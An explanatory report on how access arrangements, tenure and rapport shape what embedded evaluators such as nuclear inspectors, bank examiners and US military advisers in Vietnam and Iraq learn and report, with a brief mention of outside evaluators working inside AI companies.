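# How access arrangements and rapport affect what outside evaluators learn from the organisations they examine

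## How bad news reaches an outside evaluator

An outside evaluator examines an organisation on behalf of someone else, such as a regulator, an ally or the public. Many work from a distance, reading what the organisation sends them. Others are embedded, meaning that they work inside the organisation for weeks or longer while still employed by someone else. For example, American military advisers have lived alongside the foreign units they advised, nuclear inspectors have offices inside power plants, bank examiners keep desks at the largest banks, and since 2026 teams of safety evaluators have worked inside AI companies.

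The people inside an organisation usually know most about its problems, and they tell people they trust. Trust takes time, and it grows more easily between people who work in the same building. But closeness can also make an evaluator slow to write down a finding that would harm people they know and like. Ayres and Braithwaite (1991), in *Tripartism*, described this dilemma for business regulation in general. The conditions that help regulators and firms learn to cooperate often also encourage capture and corruption, and the usual remedies, such as rotating staff, make cooperation harder. They offered this as pure theory and asked others to test where it holds.

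### Terms of access

An access arrangement sets where an evaluator works, how long they stay, which records and people they can consult, and what they may report. Co-location means that the evaluator works daily on the premises of the organisation they examine. Tenure is how long an evaluator stays assigned to one organisation, and turnover is the rate at which evaluators leave and are replaced. Rotation is a rule that moves an evaluator elsewhere after a set time, but turnover can be high without such a rule because people resign. Rapport is a working relationship of trust between the evaluator and the people under examination. Some arrangements give the organisation a redaction right, which lets it remove material from a report before publication.

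Evaluators differ in their purpose and in what they can insist on. A military adviser's main job is to improve an ally's forces, but the adviser also reports on them. The adviser usually commands nobody in the host unit and sees what its officers are willing to show.

Nuclear inspectors check licensed plants against rules and have a legal right of access. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), an American plant must on request give inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rent-free office space for their exclusive use. The same rule, in the copy on FindLaw, entitles resident inspectors to "immediate unfettered access" equivalent to that of regular plant employees. But guidance on the NRC website records a legal opinion that plants may require an escort for non-resident inspectors in vital, radiation and contamination areas.

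A bank examiner judges whether a bank is sound, on behalf of an agency that can impose penalties. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), one of three federal bank supervisors in the United States, examines banks with $10 billion or more in assets continuously and smaller ones at intervals, according to *FDIC Could Better Address Regulatory Capture Risks* (2020), by GAO, the audit office of Congress.

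A third-party evaluator is part of neither the organisation it examines nor a government agency, and it gets access by agreement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes what an AI company looks for in an evaluator, including expertise in testing advanced models and owning no shares in the company being evaluated. The invitation has no statutory backing. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that this oversight is voluntary and that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see.

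These differences determine how much an evaluator stands to lose by giving offence. An inspector on bad terms with a plant manager can still walk the plant and read the logs, but an adviser or invited evaluator may stop being invited. Even an inspector with legal powers, though, can't force an engineer to mention a doubt that nobody has written down.

### The four steps

Bad news has to pass through four stages before anyone can act on it. The first is disclosure, in which an insider mentions the problem or it appears in a record the evaluator can read. The second is recognition, in which the evaluator sees that the remark or record matters. The third is reporting, in which the evaluator tells their superiors in words that convey how serious the problem is. The fourth is relay, in which those superiors pass the finding on unaltered to people with the power to act.

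A technician at a plant may think that a valve test proves less than everyone assumes, but never say so. Or she may mention it over lunch to an inspector who has been there a month, and the remark may get lost among the forty like it that the inspector hears each week. The inspector may instead understand the point but, because the plant manager is reasonable, raise it with him informally and leave it out of the written report. Or the inspector may include it, and the regional office may reduce it to one item in a list of areas for improvement. An outsider can't tell these four cases apart, because in each of them nothing is done about the valve.

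The terms of access affect each step differently. Where evaluators work and whom they may talk to mostly affect disclosure. Tenure affects recognition, because a person needs time to learn what is normal at a site but after enough time may take for normal what a stranger would find odd. A redaction right affects what information leaves the organisation. Relay depends largely on the evaluator's own employer, where the standard safeguard is layered review. GAO recommends that the layers involve people with differing relationships to the industry, so that no single examiner decides alone, but each extra layer also gives someone another chance to soften the finding. GAO's sample of FDIC examinations included cases in which managers had not clearly documented how they concluded that a bank had fixed a problem.

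### Reluctance to pass on bad news

Part of the difficulty is a general reluctance to tell people bad news that concerns them, which the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named the "MUM effect" in 1970 (for keeping mum about undesirable messages). Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, measured it with 360 American students. Each imagined that they had glimpsed a close friend's score on an exam that would decide whether the friend graduated, and that the friend then asked about it. On a seven-point scale, their reluctance to share the score averaged 5.44 when the friend had failed and 2.27 when the friend had passed. Whether the friend asked in person, by text or by email made no difference.

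Dibble also asked about motives. Fear of distressing the friend predicted reluctance far better (a standardised coefficient of 0.79) than fear of taking the blame (0.12), and fear of looking bad did not predict it significantly. If that holds outside the classroom, it is a problem for embedded evaluators, because rules against bribes and job offers don't address reluctance that comes from kindness. But the participants were students responding to an imagined scene. Dibble allows that close friends can also be more forthcoming than others because they want to protect each other, so rapport may not always make people quieter.

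People can be reluctant to pass on bad news even when they have no rapport with the recipient. For *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979), researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. In every city except Madrid, the strangers who found the cards sent on more with good news than with bad, though only when the message was important. That condition is worrying for evaluators because the important news they need to hear is mostly bad.

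Tesser and Rosen reported in 1975 that people tell bad news to an uninvolved third party more readily than to the person it concerns. An outside evaluator starts as such a third party, so a technician who is afraid to tell the plant manager may well tell the inspector. The advantage presumably fades if the technician comes to see the inspector as the manager's friend. An inspector who hears the news still has to pass it on, and is subject to the same reluctance, as is everyone further up.

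### Cultural capture

The second mechanism affects what evaluators believe. GAO defines regulatory capture as a regulator acting in the service of private interests at the expense of the public, because of something the interested parties have done. Bribes and promises of a job are the familiar means. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak 2014) argues that an industry can get much the same result without either, through "cultural capture", a set of shared and mostly unspoken understandings. In Kwak's account, regulators lean towards positions held by people they see as part of their own group (identity), people they look up to (status) and people they know (relationships).

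For each route he drew on experiments from psychology and economics. Trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than members of others, although the platoons had been assigned at random. Players labelled "stars", supposedly for their results in a trivia quiz but in effect at random, got better offers in a bargaining game. The most relevant evidence for embedded evaluators comes from a supermarket, where a cashier's speed depended on the speed of the colleagues behind her, who could watch her work, except when their shifts seldom overlapped. People care more about the opinions of colleagues they will see again, and an evaluator with a desk in a bank sees the bankers every day but never meets the depositors.

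Kwak also tells a story from 2010, when staff setting up a new consumer protection bureau were visiting a large financial institution. An executive from another office mistook someone in the room for one of the visitors. The person, who worked for a bank regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you." Kwak attributes the slip to regulators typically having a group of employees on site at large institutions.

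This is a single case, and Kwak accepts that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome, since a regulator who sides with a bank can nearly always give a respectable reason. Kwak (2016) repeats the point in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*. Better evidence comes from *I just cannot get you out of my head*, in which Veltrop and de Haan (2014) surveyed supervisors at two Dutch financial supervisory institutions. Supervisors who had once worked in the financial sector identified with it more. Those who identified with it more did their supervisory work less well, though this link was weaker among those with a strong professional identity. A later paper by Veltrop et al., which added an experiment, found that identifying with the sector leads to lenient supervision. Both papers trace identification to an earlier career, so they support the link from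 identity to leniency but don't show whether sitting in a bank for three years creates the identity.

Measurement remains a weak point across the field. *Cultural capture among regulators* (2025), a systematic review of 39 studies, reduces the literature to closeness, homogeneity, avoidance, identities and networks, and proposes 33 new behavioural indicators to test for them. GAO also describes avoidance: examiners may soften a finding because bank executives have made disagreement so unpleasant that they want to avoid another argument. An article in The Conversation on the Federal Reserve argues that some cultural capture is almost inevitable because supervisors must keep a close relationship with bankers to share expertise.

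A small game in *Tripartism* shows how little sympathy may be enough. A firm either complies in good faith or evades, and an agency either enforces flexibly or cracks down. The payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma: each side does best by exploiting a cooperative partner (T), next best if both cooperate (R), worse if neither does (P), and worst as the one exploited (S). A captured agency gives weight α to the firm's payoff and 1 − α to its own. Its gain from cracking down on a firm that evades is then

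α(P − T) + (1 − α)(P − S),

which falls as α rises. With the usual textbook payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 this comes to 1 − 5α, so the agency loses its reason to punish once the firm's interests carry a fifth of the weight. Capture also reduces the temptation to crack down on a firm that is complying, which is why Ayres and Braithwaite hold that some forms of it are desirable. With these payoffs, however, that temptation persists until α reaches 0.4. The agency stops punishing evaders well before it stops being tempted to harass the compliant.

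An inspector's tenure affects δ, the weight each side puts on the next round, because δ includes the probability that there will be one. Cooperation lasts only if δ exceeds both (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S), here one half and two thirds. If the inspector has an even chance of leaving before the next round, δ cannot exceed one half, and cooperation fails. Other payoffs would move these thresholds, and the players in the model are a firm and an agency, so applying it to two people who work alongside each other is a stretch. Still, the model reproduces the dilemma that replacing inspectors often destroys cooperation, while sympathy destroys enforcement.

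### A worked example

The four steps give a rough way to calculate when a long stay is worth its risks. The numbers here are invented. Each is the chance that a piece of bad news passes one step, given that it passed the earlier ones.

| Step | Newcomer | Long-serving evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Recognition | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Reporting | 0.9 | r |
| Relay | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The newcomer hears about few problems, understands half of those and reports nearly all the ones they understand. Multiplying down the column gives 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.072, or about one problem in fourteen. For the long-serving evaluator, the product is 0.6 × 0.8 × r × 0.8 = 0.384r, where r is the willingness to report. If r is still 0.9, the result is about 0.35, nearly five times the newcomer's. The two are equal when 0.384r = 0.072, so longer service helps only while r stays above about 0.19.

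On these figures, the long-serving evaluator could withhold four findings out of five and still do slightly better than the newcomer. This wide margin comes entirely from the assumed gains in disclosure and recognition. If time on site raised disclosure only to 0.3 and did nothing for recognition, r would have to stay above 0.6. Relay does not affect the comparison, since it is the same for both, but it does limit the total. If superiors pass on 80 per cent of what they get, even a perfect evaluator delivers no more than that.

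The calculation treats r as a single number, but it probably varies with how bad the news is. An evaluator might report every minor lapse but hesitate over the one finding that would end a friend's career, and then an average r of 0.8 would not be reassuring. The steps also depend on each other over time. Reporting something said in confidence may discourage people from confiding again, so a high r one year could lower disclosure the next.

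Outsiders see only the final reports. A year without alarming ones may mean that the organisation is sound, that staff said nothing, that the evaluator did not understand the problem, that the evaluator understood it but kept quiet, or that head office softened the text. Each of these failures needs a different remedy, and a rotation rule that would stop evaluators keeping quiet could make staff less willing to talk and evaluators less able to understand what they see. Any review of advisers, inspectors, examiners or AI evaluators therefore needs to establish at which step the news was lost and whether the access arrangement caused the loss.

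## American military advisers in Vietnam

American officers advised the South Vietnamese army from the mid-1950s until 1973. O'Lavin (2015), in *War on the Cheap*, explains that Washington used advisers in the early Cold War partly to avoid sending combat units, which cost more and could widen a war. Earlier missions in Greece, Korea and the Philippines had seemed to work, and he argues that this encouraged a mistaken belief that advisers could repair South Vietnam's basic weaknesses.

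Each adviser had a counterpart, the Vietnamese officer he advised. Until 1961 most advisers worked at division and regimental headquarters (Ramsey, *Advising Indigenous Forces*, 2006). In December 1961 the Secretary of Defense approved teams for provinces and for battalions in the field. The battalion teams were at first usually a captain and a sergeant. Most province chiefs were army officers, and they ran both civil government and local security. District chiefs, one level down, began to get American teams in 1964, and by the end of 1967 all 236 districts had one. The number of field advisers reached 14,332 in 1970. The Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), the American headquarters in Saigon, oversaw the advisers. General Paul Harkins led it from its creation in February 1962 until 1964.

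The standard tour was one year without family, and most advisers served about eleven months of it. An adviser with a combat unit normally spent only six months there and the rest of the year on a staff or in another advisory job.

An adviser could not give his counterpart orders. During the Korean War, American commanders could make demands of South Korean units, and the South Korean president backed them. In Vietnam the two armies kept separate chains of command, and nobody in Saigon obliged Vietnamese officers to act on American complaints. Toczek (1998) writes in *They Did Everything but Learn from It* that an adviser had no real leverage except personal persuasion, although his superiors held him responsible for the unit's performance. He could also arrange American helicopters and air strikes, which counterparts wanted, but for most purposes rapport was his main tool.

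Headquarters relied on the advisers for information about how the war was going, so an adviser's reports were partly about his own work. They were also about the South Vietnamese officer he advised, whose continuing goodwill he needed.

### Hickey's study

The fullest contemporary evidence on relationships between advisers and their Vietnamese counterparts comes from Gerald Hickey, an anthropologist at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the American military. His 1965 study, *The American Military Advisor and His Foreign Counterpart*, appears in an Army anthology, Ramsey's *Advice for Advisors* (2006). Over ten months in 1964 Hickey interviewed about 320 advisers at some seventy locations, two-thirds individually and the rest in groups. He lost many of his notes when Viet Cong guerrillas attacked the camp where he was staying, and he had to reconstruct them from memory. He spoke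 fluent Vietnamese, but his terms of reference barred him from questioning Vietnamese officers directly about their advisers, so the study gives mainly the advisers' opinions. It also doesn't measure whether advisers' reports became more accurate the longer they stayed.

Rapport depended heavily on time spent together. Advisers who lived with battalions, on patrol boats or in remote camps, sharing food and danger with their counterparts, most often had good relations with them. Advisers at the Saigon headquarters might see their counterparts only at conferences, and one general had not seen his in several months.

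Advisers learned more when they were close to the people they worked with. South Vietnamese officers in the field told advisers they trusted why they avoided combat. They had held the same rank for eight to twelve years while colleagues in Saigon rose quickly, and they expected no reward for taking risks. Some feared jail if they lost troops. Advisers in the remote camps were also the first Americans to report unrest among the montagnards, the highland peoples who served there under Vietnamese officers, before the revolt of September 1964.

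By contrast, an adviser at a corps headquarters lived in an American compound, met few Vietnamese outside work and decided that his counterpart was "lazy, sour, and dirty". A few weeks before the adviser was due to leave, the counterpart suddenly became energetic after a political reshuffle in Saigon. He then told the adviser that he had been out of favour and afraid of prison. The adviser had misread his behaviour for most of a year. With better relations, the adviser might have learned the reason earlier, though the counterpart may not have felt safe explaining until the government changed.

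The advisers Hickey interviewed estimated that it took six to eight months to learn the job and the situation well enough to work effectively. By that estimate, a six-month battalion posting ended at about the time the adviser became effective. Many also described a slump in the last month. Hickey recommended nine months for battalion and remote-camp advisers, which would leave one to three productive months, less the slump. This seems too cautious given his evidence. The estimate deserves some weight because the advisers were arguing against their own comfort. One said, "We know we may be cutting our own throats," before asking for longer tours.

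Each new adviser also arrived with no record of what his predecessor had suggested, and often proposed something that had already failed. His counterpart, unwilling to seem critical, would say nothing and not act, which baffled the American. Colleagues who knew that the previous relationship had gone badly were reluctant to talk about it. Only the Special Forces, who ran the remote camps, routinely overlapped the tours of outgoing and incoming advisers.

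Vietnamese officers, by contrast, became experienced in dealing with Americans. Ramsey quotes an adviser who said that one division commander got a new American every eleven months, knew that the man didn't speak Vietnamese and couldn't be everywhere, and "knew all about how to handle advisors". By the end of the war, many Vietnamese commanders had worked with twenty to thirty advisers. Former commanders later said that every change disturbed the unit, and recommended tours of at least eighteen months and preferably two years. Rapid turnover thus gave the Vietnamese officers a large advantage in knowing what an adviser would overlook.

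The language barrier also limited what advisers learned. Hickey estimated that reasonable fluency took 800 to 1,000 hours of intensive study, far more than most advisers received, so they depended on interpreters, many of whom interpreted badly. Some province advisers thought their counterparts' vague answers hid objections to a plan, and concluded only after comparing notes that the counterparts had probably not understood it. Longer tours would have given advisers more reason to learn the language, but unless they learned it, an extra three months would not have improved their understanding much.

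Hickey's other recommendations were meant to preserve what each adviser had learned. Every departing adviser would write his successor a short profile of the counterpart, listing the advice he had given and whether the counterpart had taken it. Outgoing and incoming advisers in similar jobs would meet for three days in Vietnam. Advisers would also hold regular group sessions attended by people from higher headquarters. The sessions would be taped so that advisers could speak frankly without a name beside each remark. They also responded to a complaint field advisers had made to Hickey, that they had no easy way to report bad news up the chain of command.

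### The case for short tours

Hickey thought a full year with a battalion might be too long because of the adviser's health, the danger and the isolation of living in a very small group. Many advisers were also tired of foreign postings and wanted only to finish the tour and go home, and it is not clear that keeping them longer would have improved their advice or reports.

Hickey also wanted to preserve the cohesion of Special Forces teams, which trained together and served together for six months. The Army planned to extend their tours to a year and replace members one at a time. Hickey opposed this because team members relied on one another under attack, as they had at the camp where he lost his notes. He accepted that a tight group could become inward-looking or give its members an excuse to avoid the Vietnamese, but thought a capable leader could control this.

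Longer tours also made the job harder to fill. According to Ramsey, the Army's chief of staff approved a programme in November 1967 to attract outstanding officers as senior province advisers for eighteen months. The chief of staff wrote to them personally and offered preference in promotion, a choice of location in Vietnam, special housing for their families and two weeks' leave with them in Hawaii. Only 35 per cent of the first group accepted, and by December 1969 the rate had risen only to 41.4 per cent. Some who refused may have disliked advisory work at any length, because by then the Army valued command of American units more highly. Even so, longer tours risked leaving the posts to less able officers, who may have been less useful in two years than able ones would have been in one.

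These arguments concerned health, morale and recruitment. Inspectors and examiners are usually rotated so that they don't become lenient over a long stay, but nobody in this debate seems to have defended short tours for that reason.

### The battle of Ap Bac

On 2 January 1963 South Vietnam's 7th Division attacked a Viet Cong battalion near the village of Ap Bac, 35 miles southwest of Saigon. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the battle, government forces outnumbered the guerrillas four to one and alone had artillery, armour and helicopters. The guerrillas still held their positions all day, shot down five helicopters and withdrew after dark. Three Americans died. The division's senior adviser, Lieutenant Colonel John Paul Vann, had held the post since spring 1962.

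Of the four steps, disclosure was hardly a problem, because American advisers were at the command post and with the troops. They saw General Huynh Van Cao, the corps commander, decide in mid-afternoon to drop paratroops west of the guerrillas and leave an escape route open to the east. Vann and his superior, Colonel Daniel Porter, protested strongly but could do nothing more. Toczek traces Cao's caution to a reprimand three months earlier, when President Ngo Dinh Diem told him that further heavy casualties would cost him promotion to general.

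Two days later a militia company refused to move into a blocking position and left an American major alone in a paddy field. Vann sent sixty advisers, cooks and communications men to rescue him, and the group captured seventeen guerrillas. The Washington Post's *Battle of Ap Bac* (1963) quotes an adviser who complained that the Vietnamese made "the same mistakes over and over again in the same way".

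Vann also recognised what he had seen and reported it. He told the reporter David Halberstam that the battle had been "a miserable damn performance, just like always". In his official report of 9 January he called the operation a failure and blamed poorly trained units, the absence of any Vietnamese officer above the rank of captain on the battlefield, reluctance to take casualties, poor use of air power and a lack of discipline. Porter forwarded it with a note calling it possibly the most revealing report from his region or the neighbouring one in a year. Vann was candid but not right about everything. He estimated 100 Viet Cong dead, while the guerrillas, who had reasons to keep the figure low, reported 18.

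The news met most resistance at the fourth step. On 4 January Harkins sent a report that admitted errors but dwelt on the courage of the helicopter crews. He also wrote that the Vietnamese had sometimes ignored their advisers, which was "par for the course". According to the State Department's note, this report went to President Kennedy on 7 January, after a newspaper article about Vietnamese troops refusing to advance had worried him. Harkins wrote it five days before Vann filed his own report, so he was not softening Vann's account. But on 10 January he publicly defended the Vietnamese soldier's courage, and on 30 January, three weeks after Vann's report, he still said that he didn't understand how anyone could call the battle a defeat. He argued that the government troops had taken their objective and the enemy had left.

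Harkins and Vann disagreed partly about what counted as winning. Harkins judged by ground taken, and Vann by whether the enemy battalion had survived. The Army's field manual, which Toczek quotes, makes the destruction of the enemy's forces the ultimate military objective, and by that standard Vann had the better case. The guerrillas had left Ap Bac the night before the troops entered it on 3 January.

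Washington had sources besides Harkins. The Army's Pacific command told the Joint Chiefs of Staff on 4 January that the battle was among the war's bloodiest and would raise enemy morale. Three days later the Joint Chiefs sent General Earle Wheeler, the Army's chief of staff, to investigate conflicting reports about the war. His team returned hopeful about the war. Admiral Harry Felt, Harkins's superior, blamed young reporters for sending bad news without checking it.

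Ap Bac supports the explanation that superiors rejected bad news. Neither a short stay nor dependence on his counterpart kept Vann quiet, and a longer posting would not have changed what Harkins said. But lost helicopters and dead Americans are hard to hide, and reporters were talking to the advisers within a day, so the episode is little guide to how many advisers wrote frankly about units whose failures were easier to hide.

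### Routine reports

In ordinary months, the pressure affected advisers earlier, before they wrote anything. Toczek describes a command that expected advisers to present their units in the best possible light and called unwelcome truths "negativism". Most advisers were career soldiers. They did not lie, he writes, but in their monthly reports they emphasised what was going well and seldom addressed their units' problems directly. This was a failure in reporting, caused by the people who would read the reports.

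Ramsey adds that MACV quietly relieved and transferred advisers whose reports were too critical or who became too frustrated with their counterparts. Advisers told Hickey that when a counterpart ignored advice and something went wrong, superiors judged the American a poor adviser and moved him, which badly damaged his career. A later RAND study, from 1969, described the resulting attitude that an adviser who complained about his counterpart's laziness or dishonesty only exposed his own incapacity.

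An adviser needed his counterpart's goodwill both to do his job and because his own army treated a bad relationship as his failure, so it is hard to separate dependence on counterparts from pressure by superiors. One former adviser said that senior advisers lost their posts mostly because they could not get on with the district chief, and rarely through incompetence or laziness. Looking back on the war, Brigadier General James Collins called the reliance on rapport dangerous because it led advisers to accept substandard performance. Ramsey replies that rapport remained the best tool available at the lowest levels.

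Short tours probably also made reports too optimistic, without anyone suppressing anything. Ramsey describes a "can-do" attitude that made advisers see every fault in the Vietnamese army as correctable and every failure as temporary. An adviser who leaves after six months may sincerely believe this, because he doesn't see the same faults persist under his successors. On balance, there is stronger evidence that pressure from superiors shaped routine reports, since there are direct accounts of advisers losing their posts. However, nobody compared new and experienced advisers' reports on the same unit, which would be the obvious way to test the effect of short tours.

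### The Hamlet Evaluation System

From January 1967 MACV measured progress in the countryside more systematically, using the Hamlet Evaluation System. Every month, the American adviser in each district graded its hamlets on eighteen indicators, nine for security and nine for development, such as schools, health care and local government. Grades ran from A, the best, to E, and hamlets under Viet Cong control received a V. A hamlet's overall grade was essentially the average of its indicator grades. Officials described people living in A, B and C hamlets as relatively secure, and at the end of 1967 they put their share at about two-thirds of the population.

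Averaging could hide poor security. Suppose A counts as 5 and E as 1, and a hamlet scores D on all nine security indicators but B on all nine development indicators. Its average is (9 × 2 + 9 × 4) / 18 = 3, or C, so it would count as relatively secure because of its school, clinic and other development.

Advisers also had too much to observe. Some 12,000 hamlets were divided among 236 district teams, so each team had about fifty to grade every month. A team had only five to eight soldiers, few of whom spoke Vietnamese, and had to get much of its information from the district chief, whose own performance the grades reflected. Hickey had seen the same problem in 1964, when headquarters asked province advisers for figures on enemy incidents, lost weapons and fortified hamlets. The advisers lacked the time or staff to collect the data, so they got it from the Vietnamese. Hickey considered this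 wasted paperwork and suggested that headquarters ask the Vietnamese directly. The larger danger was that headquarters would mistake Vietnamese claims for American observations.

Advisers had little reason to lower a hamlet's rating on the monthly form. A 1980 study of the war by the BDM Corporation for the Army, which Ramsey summarises, found that an unfavourable report embarrassed the adviser's counterpart, threatened their rapport and disappointed the Army, which expected progress.

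Later checks suggested that the scores had some value. The Simulmatics Corporation, a research contractor, reviewed the system in 1968 and judged it broadly sound for following national trends. The secure share also fell after the Viet Cong's Tet offensive early that year, so advisers did record a setback when it was plain to everyone. But accurate trends can come from inaccurate grades. If every adviser marks his hamlets half a grade too high, the change from one month to the next is still correct, but the total of secure hamlets is too high. If the pressure to show progress grows, the trend becomes unreliable too.

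Dependence on counterparts seems to have mattered more for the hamlet scores than it did at Ap Bac, because an adviser who had not visited a hamlet could not correct what the district chief told him, however frank he was willing to be. Superiors had more influence over how generously he turned those facts into a grade. In 1970 MACV revised the scoring so that advisers answered more factual questions and a computer calculated the grades. This made it harder for an adviser to choose a convenient result, but he still had to get many of his answers from the district chief.

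## American military advisers in Iraq and Afghanistan

After invading Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003, the United States again used advisers to build up allied armies. The conventional Army had to relearn the job. It had left advising to the Special Forces after Vietnam and gradually forgotten what it knew, according to *What Lessons Did We Learn (or Re-Learn) About Military Advising After 9/11?* (Hajjar, 2014).

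In Iraq the US Army placed teams of about ten or eleven people inside Iraqi divisions, brigades and battalions, where each adviser worked with one Iraqi officer. Rachel Tecott Metz's *The Cult of the Persuasive* (2023), a study of the American effort to build the Iraqi army, gives the fullest picture of these Military Transition Teams. Members served for about twelve months, usually nine of them as advisers. Many were junior officers with weak records and no earlier deployment, and they called themselves "mutts". Early teams received only eight days of adviser training. The Army left adviser posts off its 2005 list of jobs that officers needed for promotion, so ambitious officers avoided them.

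In Afghanistan most advisers also served nine months. The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), which Congress created to audit American spending there, found that these deployments turned brigade and division headquarters staff into improvised trainers (Army Times, *Why 20 years wasn't enough to train the Afghan army to win*, 2023). Twenty years would fit about 26 such tours, so an Afghan officer who served throughout could have met about as many American advisers as the longest-serving Vietnamese commanders had. Government Executive (2017) cites SIGAR's findings that the NATO training mission lacked more than half its staff and that one American officer watched *Cops* and *NCIS* to work out what to teach the police.

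### Rapport as a method

The Army expected these advisers to get results through personal relationships. In its 2009 field manual, quoted in *The United States Army and Security Force Assistance* (Milnor, 2019), the Army describes advisers as people who live, work and fight alongside foreign units but do not command them. According to the foreword, trust and confidence determine how much influence an adviser has. Rapport develops slowly and "can be ruined in an instant", according to a 2013 manual.

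Training also emphasised rapport. At a camp in Indiana, advisers bound for Iraq used interpreters and Iraqi food to rehearse dinners with Iraqi commanders. In Iraq, the deputy head of the training command told each new team that it was there to build trust and must not coerce anyone. Dozens of advisers named T. E. Lawrence, the British officer who worked with Arab rebels in the First World War, as their model.

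Hajjar, who advised Iraqi forces in 2009 and 2010, calls a strong relationship the most important part of the job. He recommends accepting hospitality, joking at one's own expense and, where possible, living on the counterpart's base. He also warns against "going native", or identifying too closely with the counterpart, a risk much like what the literature on bank regulators calls cultural capture. But he and the manuals discuss rapport mainly as a way to influence the counterpart. The Army wrote much less about whether rapport helps an adviser see a unit accurately, which he also needs to know if he has to report on it.

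### What advisers thought worked

The US Army Research Institute tried to replace anecdotes about advising with data. For *An Analysis of Cross-Cultural Behaviors for Military Advisors in the Middle East* (December 2008), Zbylut, Metcalf and colleagues surveyed 565 advisers back from Iraq and Afghanistan, mostly captains, majors and senior sergeants. The advisers rated 151 things they might have done with people from the other culture, scoring how often they had done each one, from 0 (never) to 5 (more than once a day), and how important it had been, also from 0 to 5. Of these advisers, 511 also answered fourteen questions about whether their counterpart had accepted their advice.

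The table gives some of the results. The last column is the correlation between how often advisers reported a behaviour and how receptive they thought their counterparts were.

| Behaviour | Importance (0 to 5) | Correlation with receptiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Establishing credibility | 4.28 | 0.31 |
| Sensing manipulation | 4.14 | −0.09 |
| Showing consideration and respect | 4.00 | 0.32 |
| Assessing the unit's performance | 3.85 | 0.15 |
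| Building rapport | 3.75 | 0.34 |
| Dealing with corruption | 3.72 | 0.09 |
| Conversing in the counterpart's language | 1.46 | 0.04 |

Rapport had the strongest link with receptiveness, which fits the doctrine, but the correlation was a modest 0.34. This means that differences in rapport-building account for about 12 per cent of the differences in receptiveness. The same adviser also supplied both answers, so an adviser who liked his counterpart may have remembered him as more receptive than he was. A friendly counterpart also makes rapport easier to build, so receptiveness may have led to rapport. Zbylut and colleagues warn against drawing causal conclusions.

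Advisers ranked recognising attempts to manipulate them above building rapport, and on average they had to recognise such attempts about once a week. Many clearly believed that their counterparts were managing what they saw. But advisers who more often assessed their counterparts' units reported slightly more receptive counterparts, so the results show no sign that judging a unit spoiled the relationship, though counterparts may not have known what the assessments contained.

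The advisers ranked communicating through an interpreter highest, at 4.53, and conversation in the local language near the bottom. That ranking deserves some caution, because someone who can't follow a conversation can't easily judge what he missed, and Hajjar writes that many interpreters could translate only at a basic level.

### The case against relying on persuasion

Metz argues that the Army's faith in rapport served the Army better than the mission. She describes a ladder of influence that runs from teaching to persuasion (which includes making friends), then to making aid conditional on what the counterpart does, and finally to direct command. Conditions can be combined with persuasion, but American advisers rarely went beyond persuasion, even when counterparts ignored them for years.

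Her explanation is that the Army regards ground combat as its real work and wants civilians to leave it alone. Friendly relations and rising numbers of trained soldiers give Washington no reason to interfere, whereas a general who suspends aid to an Iraqi division interrupts training and may attract press coverage. So the Army taught its advisers that pressuring the Iraqis was wrong, because Iraq was a sovereign country, and that it would backfire. Some advisers believed this, and others went along because they risked a reprimand if they used pressure.

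Metz tested the theory on Iraq between 2003 and 2011, using 317 oral histories by former advisers, declassified military records, and more than a hundred interviews, some of them with retired Iraqi generals. General George Casey, who commanded the coalition from 2004, met Prime Minister Nouri al-Maliki three times a week and tried, with little success, to talk him out of promoting loyalists and giving orders directly to army units. When the Secretary of Defense asked him to press harder, Casey refused, on the grounds that his role was to advise.

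General David Petraeus did attach conditions to American support. While running the training command, he told Ayad Allawi, then prime minister, that he would stop supporting Iraq's counter-terrorism force if Allawi took personal control of it, and Allawi gave up the idea. In 2007 he withheld resources for rebuilding police commando brigades until the government removed their commanders, which it did. The generals who followed him went back to using persuasion.

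Metz's most important claim for this report is that advisers mostly knew what was wrong. She writes that they were "constantly frustrated, not fooled". They saw commanders keep "ghost soldiers" on the payroll, men who did not exist or never turned up and whose pay the commander could pocket. They also saw units answer to militias instead of the army. Of the four steps, disclosure and recognition often worked, at least for large problems.

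Some of what advisers knew was lost in the reporting. They graded Iraqi units on a form called the Transition Readiness Assessment, which one interviewee called "trash". Major Stephen Campbell recalled that the form asked whether a force was fully manned. The force was fully manned with militiamen, so he had to colour the category green. He could write freely in the text box beside it, including that militias controlled the force, but a headquarters that only added up the colours would have missed this. A former head of the training command told Metz that he chose measures that made Iraqi forces appear to be improving.

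Biddle, Macdonald and Baker (2018) offer the main rival explanation in *Small Footprint, Small Payoff*. They agree that American aid works only when it is intrusive and conditional, and that it rarely is. But they blame the situation more than the Army, because the partner's leaders had different goals from the Americans, and Washington often could not monitor them or threaten them credibly. On this view, Petraeus could apply pressure because the extra troops of the 2007 "surge" gave him better information and made Iraq more dependent on him.

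Metz's reply about timing is good, because Petraeus threatened Allawi before the surge, while serving under Casey, who had at least as much information and leverage but didn't use them. Still, her best cases of successful pressure come from one general and concern the removal of named commanders or control of a single unit, so they don't show that conditions would have produced a sound army. Reynolds, in *Security Conditionality*, also disputes the premise that conditions are rare, calling them a "ubiquitous feature" of security assistance. Metz and Reynolds may be counting different things, because a government can attach conditions to an aid package while its advisers in the field never threaten anybody.

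Another weakness is that Metz relies largely on advisers' recollections to show that they could see what was happening. An adviser who never discovered a fraud can't describe it in an interview. Metz acknowledges that local leaders often told the Americans what the Americans wanted to hear and reformed only on paper. She is persuasive that the big failures were visible, but her claim that monitoring was rarely, if ever, the limiting factor goes further than this evidence allows.

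She also concludes that longer tours and better advisers would make little difference to American influence unless the Army changed its approach or civilians stepped in. She may be right, but tour length could still affect how much an adviser understands.

### Grading Afghan units

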